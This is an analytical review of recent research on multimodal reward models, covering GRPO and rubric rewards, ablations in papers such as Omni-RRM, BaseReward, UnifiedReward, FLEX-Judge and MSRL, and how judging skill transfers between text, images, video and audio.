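Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between rewards. Suppose both judgments choose A, but one scores the answers 8 and 6 while the other scores them 9 and 5. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.95, and their advantages are again 1 and −1. So on easy pairs, where every judgment in a group picks the right winner, the training signal comes entirely from small differences in scores and form. If all the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

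The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a judgment according to that judgment's advantage. Write ρ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL.

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so changing a token's probability by more than that in one update gains nothing. KL measures how far the model has moved from its fine-tuned version, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

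GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a judgment. If a judgment picks the right answer for a false reason, training therefore makes the false reason more likely along with the verdict.

### The rubric term rewards form

The reward would not detect that false reason. The coverage score requires only some text under each criterion, and the comparison score checks for certain words. A judgment with "A is better than B" under all five headings gets the full rubric reward. So does one that praises A for mentioning a dog when the photograph shows a kitchen with no dog. Only the reward for agreeing with the teachers' winner and scores depends on the photograph.

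The rubric term may have little effect. After fine-tuning, most judgments probably cover all five criteria already, and a reward that every member of the group receives cancels out of the advantage. Kong and colleagues found that raising the term's weight made the justifications more complete but had little effect on accuracy. In practice, the term probably serves mainly to stop the model from omitting its reasons during reinforcement learning.

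### What the ablations hold fixed

To test the value of the rubric, Kong and colleagues trained a second model, Omni-RM, with the same backbone and two-stage procedure, but it writes no reasons in either stage. At 7 billion parameters, the version with the rubric averaged 71.8% over the four benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for Omni-RM. The gap was 12.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 11.5 on video, but only about 3 on VL-RewardBench and on synthetic speech. At 3 billion parameters, the averages were 65.0% with the rubric and 58.9% for Omni-RM.

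This is good evidence that training on reasons helped, but weaker evidence for the rubric, because there was no version with free-form reasons. The five fixed criteria might matter, or a few hundred tokens of any sensible comparison might work as well.

Fine-tuning alone scored 63.7%, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO scored 71.8%, with the same backbone, pairs and output format. But the two-stage version also had more training, with twice the learning rate in the second stage. There was no run with longer or more aggressive fine-tuning to compare it with, so some of the 8.1-point gain could come from the extra training or higher learning rate rather than from GRPO.

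Together, the two tests suggest that the reasons and the reinforcement learning may depend on each other. Omni-RM went through both stages but scored only about the same as the version with the rubric but no reinforcement learning (64.4% and 63.7%). Confirming this would require a fourth model, trained with fine-tuning only and no reasons.

The earlier comparison with LLaVA-Critic's data (68.0% against 58.8% after both stages) is consistent with this, though it is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues kept the backbone, the amount of data and the number of training steps the same, and they averaged three runs. Reinforcement learning added 7.5 points to the Omni-Preference model and 0.5 to the model trained on LLaVA-Critic's data. But because each dataset had its own reward rules, a poor reward for the LLaVA-Critic data would produce the same gap as poor data.

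### Reasons for verdicts that people gave

In Omni-RRM, the teachers supply both the preference labels and the explanations. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the labels from people and uses the teacher only to explain them. Its reward model judges generated and edited images, and its data consists of 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets, which had labels but no explanations.

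The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the request, the two images and a hint that gives the human preference. It writes an explanation comparing the images on up to four aspects, such as how well each follows the request and whether it has visual flaws, and scores each aspect from 1 to 4. A second step removes explanations that don't support the human preference. In this step, the teacher rereads its explanation without the hint and picks the better image. About 72% of the explanations pass.

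This step can catch only some hallucinations, though Wang, Wei and colleagues present it as a filter against them. Their published prompt for it includes the request and the written explanation but no images. If people preferred A and the teacher invents a flaw in B, the explanation still leads to the right answer and passes.

The teacher then scores each image on its own, using the comparison as a guide, so that the finished model can also rate a single image. Finally, an 8-billion-parameter student learns by supervised fine-tuning to write both kinds of judgment without the hint. The table gives the accuracy of the student, the teacher and two other models on five tests.

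| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained backbone (8B) | 59.4% | 61.7% | 51.9% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| Teacher (32B) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| Student copying the teacher's own judgments (8B) | 57.4% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2% | 70.3% | 66.2% | 69.8% | 80.1% |

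The student that copied the teacher directly did worse than the teacher on every test, and on one it did worse than its own untrained backbone. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the gap between the two students to their method of producing reasons. A simpler explanation is that RationalRewards learned from the human labels, while the copying student learned from a teacher that is wrong on a quarter to a third of such pairs. Training a scalar model on the same 80,000 labels would help show which explanation is right.

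Wang, Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that the student model's quality is "upper-bounded by the teacher model". They give fine-grained physics and culturally specific taste as likely blind spots. The quoted limit makes more sense as a claim about what the reasons can contain than about accuracy, since the student scores 0.1 to 3.8 points higher than the teacher on all five tests. If the teacher can't detect that a shadow falls the wrong way, it can't explain a human preference that depends on the shadow.

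A reward model can outscore even the teachers that supplied the verdicts it was trained on. Omni-RRM-7B scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on all four benchmarks that Kong and colleagues used, and higher than Doubao on two of the three with a Doubao score. Discarding the pairs on which the teachers disagreed probably helped. But on the reasoning questions of VL-RewardBench, Omni-RRM was ten points behind Doubao (67.1% against 77.3%).

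### The case for a plain scalar model

BaseReward uses no written reasons. Before choosing that design, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several types of reward model on the same dataset of about 200,000 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for the types that needed them.

| Type of reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Writes a critique, then outputs a score | 63.9% | 62.8% |
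| Names the winner, no reasons | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Writes reasons, fine-tuning only | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Writes reasons, with reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 82.2% | 71.4% |

The scalar model came first on VL-RewardBench and nearly last on Multimodal RewardBench. Much of its deficit came from safety and bias, where it scored 42.9% to R1-Reward's 99.6%, and coding, where it scored 49.3% to R1-Reward's 79.6%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspected that the generative models were drawing on knowledge from their pretraining, and that a scalar model could catch up with the right data. They also preferred the scalar type because it needs little enough compute to run inside reinforcement learning. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) also uses a scalar model, accepting limited interpretability in exchange for simplicity and speed.

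The final model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a small network on top that outputs the score. Most scalar reward models use a single linear layer instead. Replacing that layer with two layers and a nonlinear function between them raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. Networks with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. The lack of a trend suggests that results vary noticeably between runs, so the true benefit of the second layer could be smaller. Two common additions to the loss, a penalty that keeps scores near zero and a correction for answer length, did not help.

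The training set has 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, four of which are text-only. It is nearly 70 times the size of Omni-Preference, and training used 64 H100 GPUs.

BaseReward scored 80.9% on VL-RewardBench when each category counts equally, well above R1-Reward's 71.4%. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8%, more than nine points behind R1-Reward. The prediction about data was half right, since accuracy on safety rose to 81.5% but accuracy on coding stayed at 50.3%, close to guessing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the coding result to the lack of coding preferences in their data, which is plausible but untested. Averaging the scores of two BaseReward models with different backbones added another two points on VL-RewardBench and about one on Multimodal RewardBench.

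BaseReward scores each answer without seeing the others, and some of the advantage of generative models may come from reading the answers together, with or without reasons. The single-pass design of Yang and colleagues allows a scalar model to do this as well. Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it in the input, though not on those after it, so they shuffle the order during training. The loss extends Bradley–Terry to any number of answers:

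loss = −ln (e^(score of the best answer) / sum of e^(score) over all answers).

With two answers, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

On a Molmo2-4B backbone, scoring the answers together averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for scoring them separately. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring was better on three of the six. The benefit of scoring answers together seems to depend heavily on the backbone. It was more consistent on the two benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of four answers, both of which Yang and colleagues built themselves.

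Their best model, also built on Molmo2-4B, averaged 71.2% over the six benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for the larger R1-Reward. Like BaseReward, their model was weak on Multimodal RewardBench, where it scored 73.2% and R1-Reward scored 82.2%.

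## Transfer between text, images and video

Preference pairs are plentiful for text and scarce for video, so developers would save a lot of labelling if a reward model could learn to judge in one modality and apply the skill in another. Some developers train on several modalities together, while others start with text and add images later or not at all. Both approaches have raised accuracy on image and video benchmarks, but two of the resulting reward models did much worse than their own backbone when an outside team tested them on video.

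### Joint training on images, video and audio

Kong and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter Omni-RRM on parts of Omni-Preference, keeping the backbone, settings and two training stages the same. They tested on the reasoning portion of VL-RewardBench for images, ShareGPT-Video for video, and synthetic speech for audio.

| Training data | Pairs | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
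| None (untrained backbone) | 0 | 53.7% | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| Images, video and audio | 41,000 | 58.5% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Images and audio | 28,800 | 55.7% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Video and audio | 24,000 | 53.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Audio only | 11,800 | 52.4% | 65.8% | 63.8% |

Removing images or video lowered accuracy on all three tests, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the modalities share preference signals. But most of the losses were small. On the video and audio tests, no model trained on a partial dataset scored more than 1.6 points below the one trained on the full dataset. The differences on the image test were larger, but it has only 318 pairs, so the 2.8-point loss from removing the video data amounts to about nine pairs. Kong and colleagues averaged three runs but do not report how much they varied.

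Removing a modality also shrinks the training set. The pair counts in the table come from the sizes of the dataset's parts, and Kong and colleagues do not mention replacing the missing pairs. The full model therefore seems to have trained on about 3.5 times as many pairs as the audio-only model, with proportionally more updates, so its lead could come from the amount of data instead of the variety. A fairer test would compare 24,000 pairs of video and audio with 24,000 pairs drawn from all three modalities. There was also no run with only images and video, so we can't tell whether adding audio pairs to those two helps.

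The audio-only model gained 7.7 points on video, 83% of the full model's gain, even though its reward training included no images or video. Adding 12,200 video pairs to the image and audio data raised video accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of the gain on video seems to come from a general skill at comparing answers, which the model could learn from any modality.

Much of this skill probably comes from learning to write reasons. The audio-only model, which learned to write them, scored 65.8% on video, while Omni-RM, the version without reasons, scored 60.0% despite training on all three modalities. The skill also extended to plain text, although every training pair involved an image, a video or a recording. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between text replies, Omni-RRM scored 68.6% at 3 billion parameters and 69.8% at 7 billion, compared with 63.5% and 67.6% for its backbones.

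Some of the gain may come from fewer format errors and ties. The output must follow a strict format with two scores, a set of reasons and a matching verdict. The untrained backbone may lose points by getting the format wrong or calling the answers equal, and reward training in any modality would fix both problems. A preference for certain wording could also transfer, since it doesn't depend on the image or video.

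Images are the exception, because both models trained without image pairs scored slightly below the untrained backbone on them. What the models learned from audio and video did not help there. The video test may be easier to pass with general skill, because Kong and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in ratings. They describe those ratings as human, but the paper they cite for the dataset has "from Language Model Reward" in its title.

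### Joint training on four visual tasks

A larger experiment found clearer benefits from mixing tasks. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward by supervised fine-tuning of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on about 236,000 examples. The examples cover four tasks: judging text answers about images, text answers about videos, generated images and generated videos. The labels come from existing human and AI judgments, some comparing two candidates and others scoring one.

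The team also trained a separate model on each task and tested it on all four.

| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained backbone) | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| Answers about images | 47.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Answers about videos | 40.2% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Generated images | 41.0% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |
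| Generated videos | 36.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| All four | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

(Wang, Zang and colleagues label the last column as GenAI-Bench, but its figures match their results on another benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench.)

Every single-task model outscored the backbone on every test. Training on answers about images raised accuracy on answers about videos by 13.3 points, about half the gain from training on videos directly. The first column is harder to interpret. It comes from VL-RewardBench, which includes many pairs chosen because small models get them wrong, and none of the single-task models reaches 50%. A model can improve from 30% to 40% on such pairs by losing a bias that favored wrong answers, without getting better at interpreting images.

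UnifiedReward, which was trained on all four tasks, beat each specialist on its own task by 7 to 19 points. To check whether longer training explained the gap, Wang, Zang and colleagues repeated each specialist's data until it had received as many updates as UnifiedReward. This raised the specialists' scores by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the number of updates was not the main cause. The larger number of distinct examples could still matter, because the extra updates gave the specialists no new examples.

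In another of their experiments, which comes closer to separating variety from quantity, variety seemed to replace a good deal of task-specific data. A model trained on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks scored 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, while the specialist trained on 50,000 examples of answers about images scored 47.4%. On answers about videos, the model trained on all four tasks scored 73.0%, and a specialist with five times as many examples of that task scored 74.2%.

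Data from other tasks seems to help a task with little data only up to a point, beyond which it crowds out that task's own data. Tripling the data for the other three tasks while keeping the generated-video data at 10,000 examples lowered accuracy on generated video from 71.5% to 69.8%. Tripling the generated-video data as well raised it to 72.9%.

UnifiedReward's gain on video answers also shrinks on unfamiliar data, from 35.8 points on ShareGPTVideo to 1.4 on VideoRewardBench. Its 84.0% comes from 1,000 pairs in ShareGPTVideo, which also supplied 51,000 of the training examples. On VideoRewardBench, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 56.6% for UnifiedReward and 55.2% for its backbone.

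Recent reward models extend joint training to generated video with sound. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a model, trained on human preferences, that judges picture quality, sound quality and whether the text, video and audio form a coherent event. It notes that earlier models such as UnifiedReward-Think had no training comparisons of this kind. *AVC-Reward* (2026) focuses on whether sound and picture match, and uses that score to train a video generator. To judge whether a door's slam is heard at the moment it closes, a model must compare the sound with the picture. It is unlikely to learn this from pairs that contain only images or only audio, however good its general judging skill.

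### A thousand text judgments

The cheapest approach is to train on text alone. In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the idea from multilingual models, where fine-tuning in one language often improves performance in others because the languages share representations. They reasoned that a multimodal model might similarly carry judging skill from text to images.

Their training set has about 1,000 judgments of text answers, generated with JudgeLRM, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters. The team kept judgments whose scores matched GPT-4o's, favouring those with long reasoning. They included both judgments that scored one answer and judgments that compared two, on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on this set.

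| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After text training | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 36.3% | 48.6% | 23.5% | 48.0% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, pairs with ties | 42.3% | 53.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 31.9% | 43.3% | 34.9% | 38.2% |
| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 38.6% | 47.4% | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| GenAI-Bench, generated video | 37.6% | 44.8% | 38.5% | 37.1% |

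MLLM-as-a-Judge compares a model's verdicts with human ones on 14 image datasets. Nine of the ten comparisons in the table show a gain. On VL-RewardBench, both trained models beat LLaVA-Critic-7B, which scored 43.7% in the same test, although LLaVA-Critic was trained on 113,000 examples about images.

The size of the gains depends heavily on the baseline, which is suspiciously low. On the reasoning questions of VL-RewardBench, Ko and colleagues measured 28.7% for untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, far below chance, while Kong and colleagues measured 57.8% for the same model on the same type of question. After text training, the model scored 61.1%, a gain of 32 points from the first baseline and about 3 from the second. The benchmark's creators revised it after Ko and colleagues had finished their experiments, which may explain part of the gap between the baselines, but the prompt and the handling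 of unclear verdicts probably matter more.

The order of the output gives better evidence that the reasoning helped. Ko and colleagues trained a variant on the same judgments, but with the verdict before the reasons. With the Qwen2.5-VL backbone, it scored 39.3% on VL-RewardBench, against 48.6% for the version that reasons first, and the gap was similar with the other backbone. Omni-RRM also puts its verdict before its reasons, so this result suggests that reversing its template could help.

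Training on text judgments helped little on most audio tasks, evidently because a model can learn from text how to weigh two arguments but not how to hear that a voice sounds artificial. Ko and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5-Omni version to rate the quality of speech recordings and the similarity of speakers' voices, then measured the correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On NISQA, a speech-quality dataset, text training raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.55. On individual recordings in two other speech-quality datasets, BVCC and SOMOS, it reached only 0.08 and 0.15, and on speaker similarity 0.27. Models trained specifically for these tasks reach 0.69 to 0.90. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.45 on speaker similarity, although Ko and colleagues say that their model outperforms it.

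The method was also tested on a model that reads molecular structures. When the trained judge chose among 16 answers about whether molecules pass through a membrane, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.9% with the default prompt. The judge was trained without molecular preference data, though its backbone could already interpret molecular structures.

As the training set of text judgments grew, accuracy rose on text benchmarks but fell on two image benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and MJ-Bench (which tests generated images). Ko and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an earlier ability. They think the language model at the core of the backbone becomes worse at using visual and audio features. Keeping the dataset small limits the damage, as does using JudgeLRM to write the judgments. JudgeLRM shares that core language model, so the backbone already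 assigns its text a high probability and training needs to change less.

Ko and colleagues also trained a version on 1,000 judgments about images, which scored 43.8% on VL-RewardBench, below the text version. They conclude that data quality matters more than modality. However, the image judgments came from their own trained model without GPT-4o's scores as a check, so quality and modality changed together. The experiment shows that poor image data can be worse than good text data, but not how text compares with equally good image data.

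### From text to captions to images

MSRL uses about 440,000 text examples and still improves when images are added. Wang, Huo and colleagues add the images gradually so that the model doesn't have to handle a new task and a new type of input at once.

Training begins with text alone. From 40,000 examples with written reasons, the model learns to write a judgment. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. During this text stage, the team freezes the vision encoder, which turns an image into numerical features, and the projector, which passes those features to the language model.

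The next stage uses about 19,400 multimodal preference pairs, with each image or video replaced by a caption from GPT-5. In the traffic light example, the caption would describe a red light with a sign showing arrows straight ahead, left and right. The model can then choose "three" over "two" from the text alone. It also gets a small extra reward for naming the type of task, such as image understanding or video generation. Some of the earlier text pairs stay in the training data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them.

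The model then learns to judge from the image itself, in a step Wang, Huo and colleagues call cross-modal knowledge distillation. Given a caption, the model first writes several judgments. The team takes the majority verdict, discards judgments that disagree with it or break the format, and keeps the remaining one with the highest confidence. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to produce both the caption and that judgment from the original image. The teacher is the version of the model that reads captions, and its majority verdict can be wrong because this step does not check it against the preference label.

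Training ends with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with real images and videos. The model writes a caption first, then its reasons and verdict.

An answer about a photograph, unlike an ordinary text reply, has to match a particular scene. If a caption replaces the photograph, the model can learn to check for that match in text, which it already handles well. When the photograph is restored, the reasoning stays the same, but the model has to get the facts from the image instead of the caption.

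This works only if the caption contains the facts that matter. If GPT-5 left out the arrow sign, the model would lack the information to choose correctly. For VL-RewardBench, the captions seem good enough. The best caption-trained model scored 75.5% when GPT-5 captions replaced the benchmark's images, while the finished model scored 75.9% with the images. Captions are probably less adequate for generated images and video, where the better candidate may differ in lighting or smoothness of motion.

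The table shows what happened when Wang, Huo and colleagues left out each part, using InternVL3.5-8B as the backbone.

| Training | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (untrained backbone) | 52.7% |
| Multimodal pairs only, no written reasons | 66.6% |
| Full MSRL | 75.9% |
| MSRL without the text stage | 68.8% |
| MSRL without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3% |
| MSRL without distillation | 73.4% |
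| MSRL without the final multimodal stage | 72.6% |

The headline gain, from 66.6% to 75.9%, cannot be attributed to text data alone, because the 66.6% model learned only to output the correct letter, while MSRL also uses written reasons and reinforcement learning. A closer comparison is with the version of MSRL that omits the text stage, which scores 7.1 points lower than the full version. That difference still includes the effect of the 40,000 examples that taught the model how to write a judgment.

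Each half of the caption work contributes less, at 1.6 and 2.5 points. No run left out both halves, so these figures may understate their combined value, since one half could partly make up for the absence of the other. The version without the final stage beat the 66.6% model by 6 points, but it still used multimodal labels, because the caption pairs come from multimodal preference datasets and keep those datasets' labels.

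MSRL outscored the model trained only on multimodal pairs on several benchmarks. It scored 80.5% against 76.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, 75.7% against 70.2% on generated images, and 81.4% against 68.3% on generated video. It also scored 85.5% against 80.6% on ShareGPTVideo, though that collection supplied some of the training pairs for both models.

Ko and colleagues found that training on more text did harm, but Wang, Huo and colleagues found that it helped. The training methods differ enough to explain this. Ko and colleagues trained their model to imitate fixed text. Most of MSRL's text training was reinforcement learning on judgments that the model wrote itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, which should disturb existing abilities less. MSRL also returned to training on images afterwards, so its final scores would not show any temporary damage. I expect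 the return to images matters most, but neither paper tests this directly.

### Two large drops on video

Results on VideoRewardBench are less encouraging about transfer. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark from ten existing video benchmarks. They screened most of the questions with definite answers, removing any that a strong model could answer without the video or that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly with it. The better and worse answers average nearly the same length (103 and 105 words), so a preference for longer answers doesn't help.

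Scores on the benchmark were low. Of the 28 reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only four scored above 60%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.6%. Scores were also low on Yang and colleagues' own four-way video test, where their best model picked the best answer 50.7% of the time and guessing would give 25%.

The table compares specialised reward models with their backbones on VideoRewardBench.

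| Reward model | Video in reward training | Backbone | Reward model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | No | 55.2% | 57.1% | +1.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | No | 57.6% | 63.0% | +5.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | No | 54.6% | 60.5% | +5.9 |
| UnifiedReward | Yes | 55.2% | 56.6% | +1.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Yes | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| R1-Reward | No | 54.6% | 39.0% | −15.6 |
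| Flex-Judge | No | 54.6% | 34.6% | −20.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that R1-Reward and Flex-Judge dropped by 15.6% and 20%. These are percentage points. As a share of the backbone's accuracy, the losses are 29% and 37%. (The opposite confusion also occurs. Kong and colleagues call Omni-RRM's overall improvement a 17.7% "absolute gain", but it is a relative gain, equal to 10.8 points.)

Three of the models that improved had no video in their reward training, so transfer from images to video is possible. LLaVA-Critic-72B had learned to judge from still images, but it also benefited from seeing more of the video. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% with a single frame to 63.0% with 64 frames.

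Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not necessarily improve transfer between modalities. The results support that, but reinforcement learning can't explain both large drops, because Flex-Judge used only supervised fine-tuning. UnifiedReward-Think used reinforcement learning and lost less than a point. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced that model, reports that long reasoning made its judgments more reliable on other visual benchmarks. R1-Reward and Flex-Judge, the two models with large drops, are both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and both write out long reasoning. Skywork-VL Reward has the same backbone but outputs only a score, and it improved.

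### What might explain the drops

A reward model that had lost all ability to understand video would still score about 50% if it always chose one of the two answers. R1-Reward scored 39.0% and Flex-Judge 34.6%, so they either preferred the worse answer or often failed to choose. Failing to choose seems more likely. When Zhang and colleagues couldn't extract a verdict automatically, they had another model classify the output as A, B, a tie or unknown, and ties and unknowns presumably counted as errors. If 29% of R1-Reward's outputs and 37% of Flex-Judge's had no usable verdict, and the rest were as accurate as the backbone's, that would produce exactly the reported scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many outputs had no usable verdict.

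The voting results fit this explanation. Taking the majority of nine verdicts helped R1-Reward far more than it helped its backbone, and with up to 21 samples the two approached a similar ceiling. If R1-Reward had lost the ability to judge video, repeated sampling should not have closed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also used each specialised model's official prompt but a general one for untrained models, so R1-Reward and its backbone were compared with different instructions as well as different weights. This was a reasonable way to get the best performance from each model, but an official prompt written for images may not suit video well.

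Breaking the scores down by category shows where the losses occurred. All four models in the table use Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Category | Pairs | Backbone | Skywork-VL Reward | R1-Reward | Flex-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, long answers | 283 | 56.2% | 65.7% | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| Perception, short answers | 413 | 37.5% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 35.1% |
| Knowledge | 238 | 53.8% | 52.9% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
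| Reasoning | 278 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| Safety | 351 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |

R1-Reward did slightly better than the backbone on short answers (a single option, or a yes or no), and Flex-Judge did slightly worse. All the large losses were in categories with long answers. Long answers may make it harder for these models to reach a clear verdict, but the backbone was already so weak on short answers that accuracy there could not have fallen much.

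The safety category accounts for about half of each overall drop. The backbone's 80.1% on safety is unusually high, since the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model scored only 44.7%. The better answer in a safety pair is often a refusal, so the smaller model may simply favour refusals. Without the safety category, the backbone scores 47% and the two reward models score about 36% each, which is still a large drop of about 11 points.

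The number of frames explains little. R1-Reward, Flex-Judge and their backbone all received 64 frames per video, and Kong and colleagues found R1-Reward's drop on ShareGPT-Video using 20 frames.

Flex-Judge's transfer to video may depend on the type of task. In its developers' own test, the Qwen2.5-VL version improved by 7.2 points at comparing two videos generated from the same prompt. In VideoRewardBench, the model instead judges two written answers about one real video. The two tests also use different prompts and count ties differently, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the task.

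A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give each reward model and its backbone the same prompt, have them generate their reasoning, and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" where the verdict belongs. Every pair would then produce a choice. If R1-Reward and Flex-Judge recovered most of their losses, the problem would be mainly in how they express a verdict, and developers could fix it without collecting any video preferences.

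## Transfer to audio and other inputs absent from training

Transferring to audio is a harder test than transferring to video, because video consists of images, which most reward models train on. Jin and colleagues built Omni-Reward partly to measure such transfer. Their training pairs cover only four of the nine tasks in their benchmark, so the other five test transfer.

### Human labels, AI labels and written criteria

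About 248,000 of the training pairs come from existing datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. For example, people chose between the images in the 50,000 pairs from HPDv2, while AI models labelled the 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V.

Jin and colleagues made the remaining 69,000 pairs by giving GPT-4o an existing pair and asking it to write a criterion that favours one of the two answers, along with the matching label. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B then checked, without human review, that the label followed from the criterion.

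Changing the criterion can reverse which clip is preferred. In one benchmark example, the prompt asks for a woman's speech followed by a dog barking and whimpering. Of the two clips, the second is better when judged on clear enunciation, but the first is better when judged on how easily the three sounds can be told apart.

The main reward model is a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its backbone is MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open-weight model that accepts text, images, video and audio. Training updates the language model and the layer that outputs the score, but not the image and audio encoders. The audio encoder therefore extracts the same information from a recording as it did before training, so any gain on audio must come from better use of that information.

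### Accuracy on trained and untrained tasks

The table excludes pairs that the human labellers called equal.

| Task | In reward training | Backbone | Reward model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Yes | 74.0% | 85.8% | +11.7 |
| Answers about images | Yes | 66.1% | 72.8% | +6.7 |
| Generated images | Yes | 58.5% | 67.1% | +8.6 |
| Generated video | Yes | 61.2% | 72.8% | +11.6 |
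| Answers about videos | No | 71.6% | 79.5% | +7.9 |
| Answers about audio | No | 69.8% | 75.4% | +5.7 |
| Generated sound | No | 54.8% | 66.4% | +11.6 |
| Generated 3D objects | No | 54.9% | 77.7% | +22.7 |
| Edited images | No | 48.8% | 65.7% | +16.9 |

Accuracy rose on every task, and by more on the untrained tasks (13.0 points on average) than on the trained ones (9.7), partly because the backbone scored close to chance on three of the five untrained tasks and so had more room to improve.

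The largest gains also came on inputs fairly similar to those in training. The benchmark presents each 3D object as images rendered from several angles, so the reward model compares pictures with a caption, as it did in training. Judging edited images is a new task, but it also involves only pictures and text. Audio is the only modality in the table that was wholly absent from the training pairs.

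With tied pairs included, the gain on generated sound looks far larger, at 42 points (from 21.9% to 64.0%). Most of that difference probably comes from how ties are handled. The backbone has to predict ties itself and may have predicted too many, whereas Jin and colleagues chose the scalar model's tie threshold to suit the benchmark.

They also trained a generative reward model, using reinforcement learning on 10,000 of the pairs. Its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cannot take audio. It improved on 3D objects (64.8% to 72.3%) and edited images (50.7% to 55.6%), but got worse at judging answers about videos (78.9% to 75.5%) and generated video (64.6% to 62.0%). The different backbone and much smaller training set make it hard to compare with the scalar model, but both models improved on 3D objects and edited images.

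### Which training data helped

Jin and colleagues retrained the scalar model on parts of the data. The table gives the results for the five tasks absent from training, again excluding ties.

| Training data | Answers about videos | Answers about audio | Generated sound | 3D objects | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained backbone) | 71.6% | 69.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| Text replies | 76.8% | 74.6% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
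| Answers about images | 77.9% | 74.3% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 61.4% |
| Generated images and video | 59.7% | 63.5% | 58.8% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| All | 79.5% | 75.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 65.7% |
| All except the pairs with GPT-4o's criteria | 74.2% | 59.3% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 58.9% |

Training on text replies alone gave 4.8 of the 5.7 points gained on answers about audio. Training on generated images and video gave nearly all of the gain on 3D objects, but lowered accuracy on answers about audio to 6.3 points below the backbone's. Transfer seems to depend less on the modality than on whether the reward model is judging written answers or generated media.

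Generated sound is an exception to this pattern. Training on answers about images raised scores on generated sound by 8.8 points, while training on generated images and video raised them by only 4.0. The image-answer data is about twice as large as either of the other two sets, which may explain part of the difference.

The strong effect of text also raises a doubt about the audio result, because a model can get better at comparing two written answers about a recording without getting better at using the recording. Omni-RRM's audio-only version also showed a skill that wasn't specific to audio, since it improved on video. Scoring the same answers with the audio removed would help distinguish better comparison of text from better use of the recording.

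The last row of the table shows how much the criteria matter. Without GPT-4o's pairs, accuracy fell to 59.3% on answers about audio, about ten points below the untrained backbone, and from 85.8% to 62.3% on text replies. When two criteria require opposite verdicts on the same pair, a model that applies one fixed standard of quality will get one of them wrong. Untrained judges have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion disagreed with the model's own preference than when it agreed.

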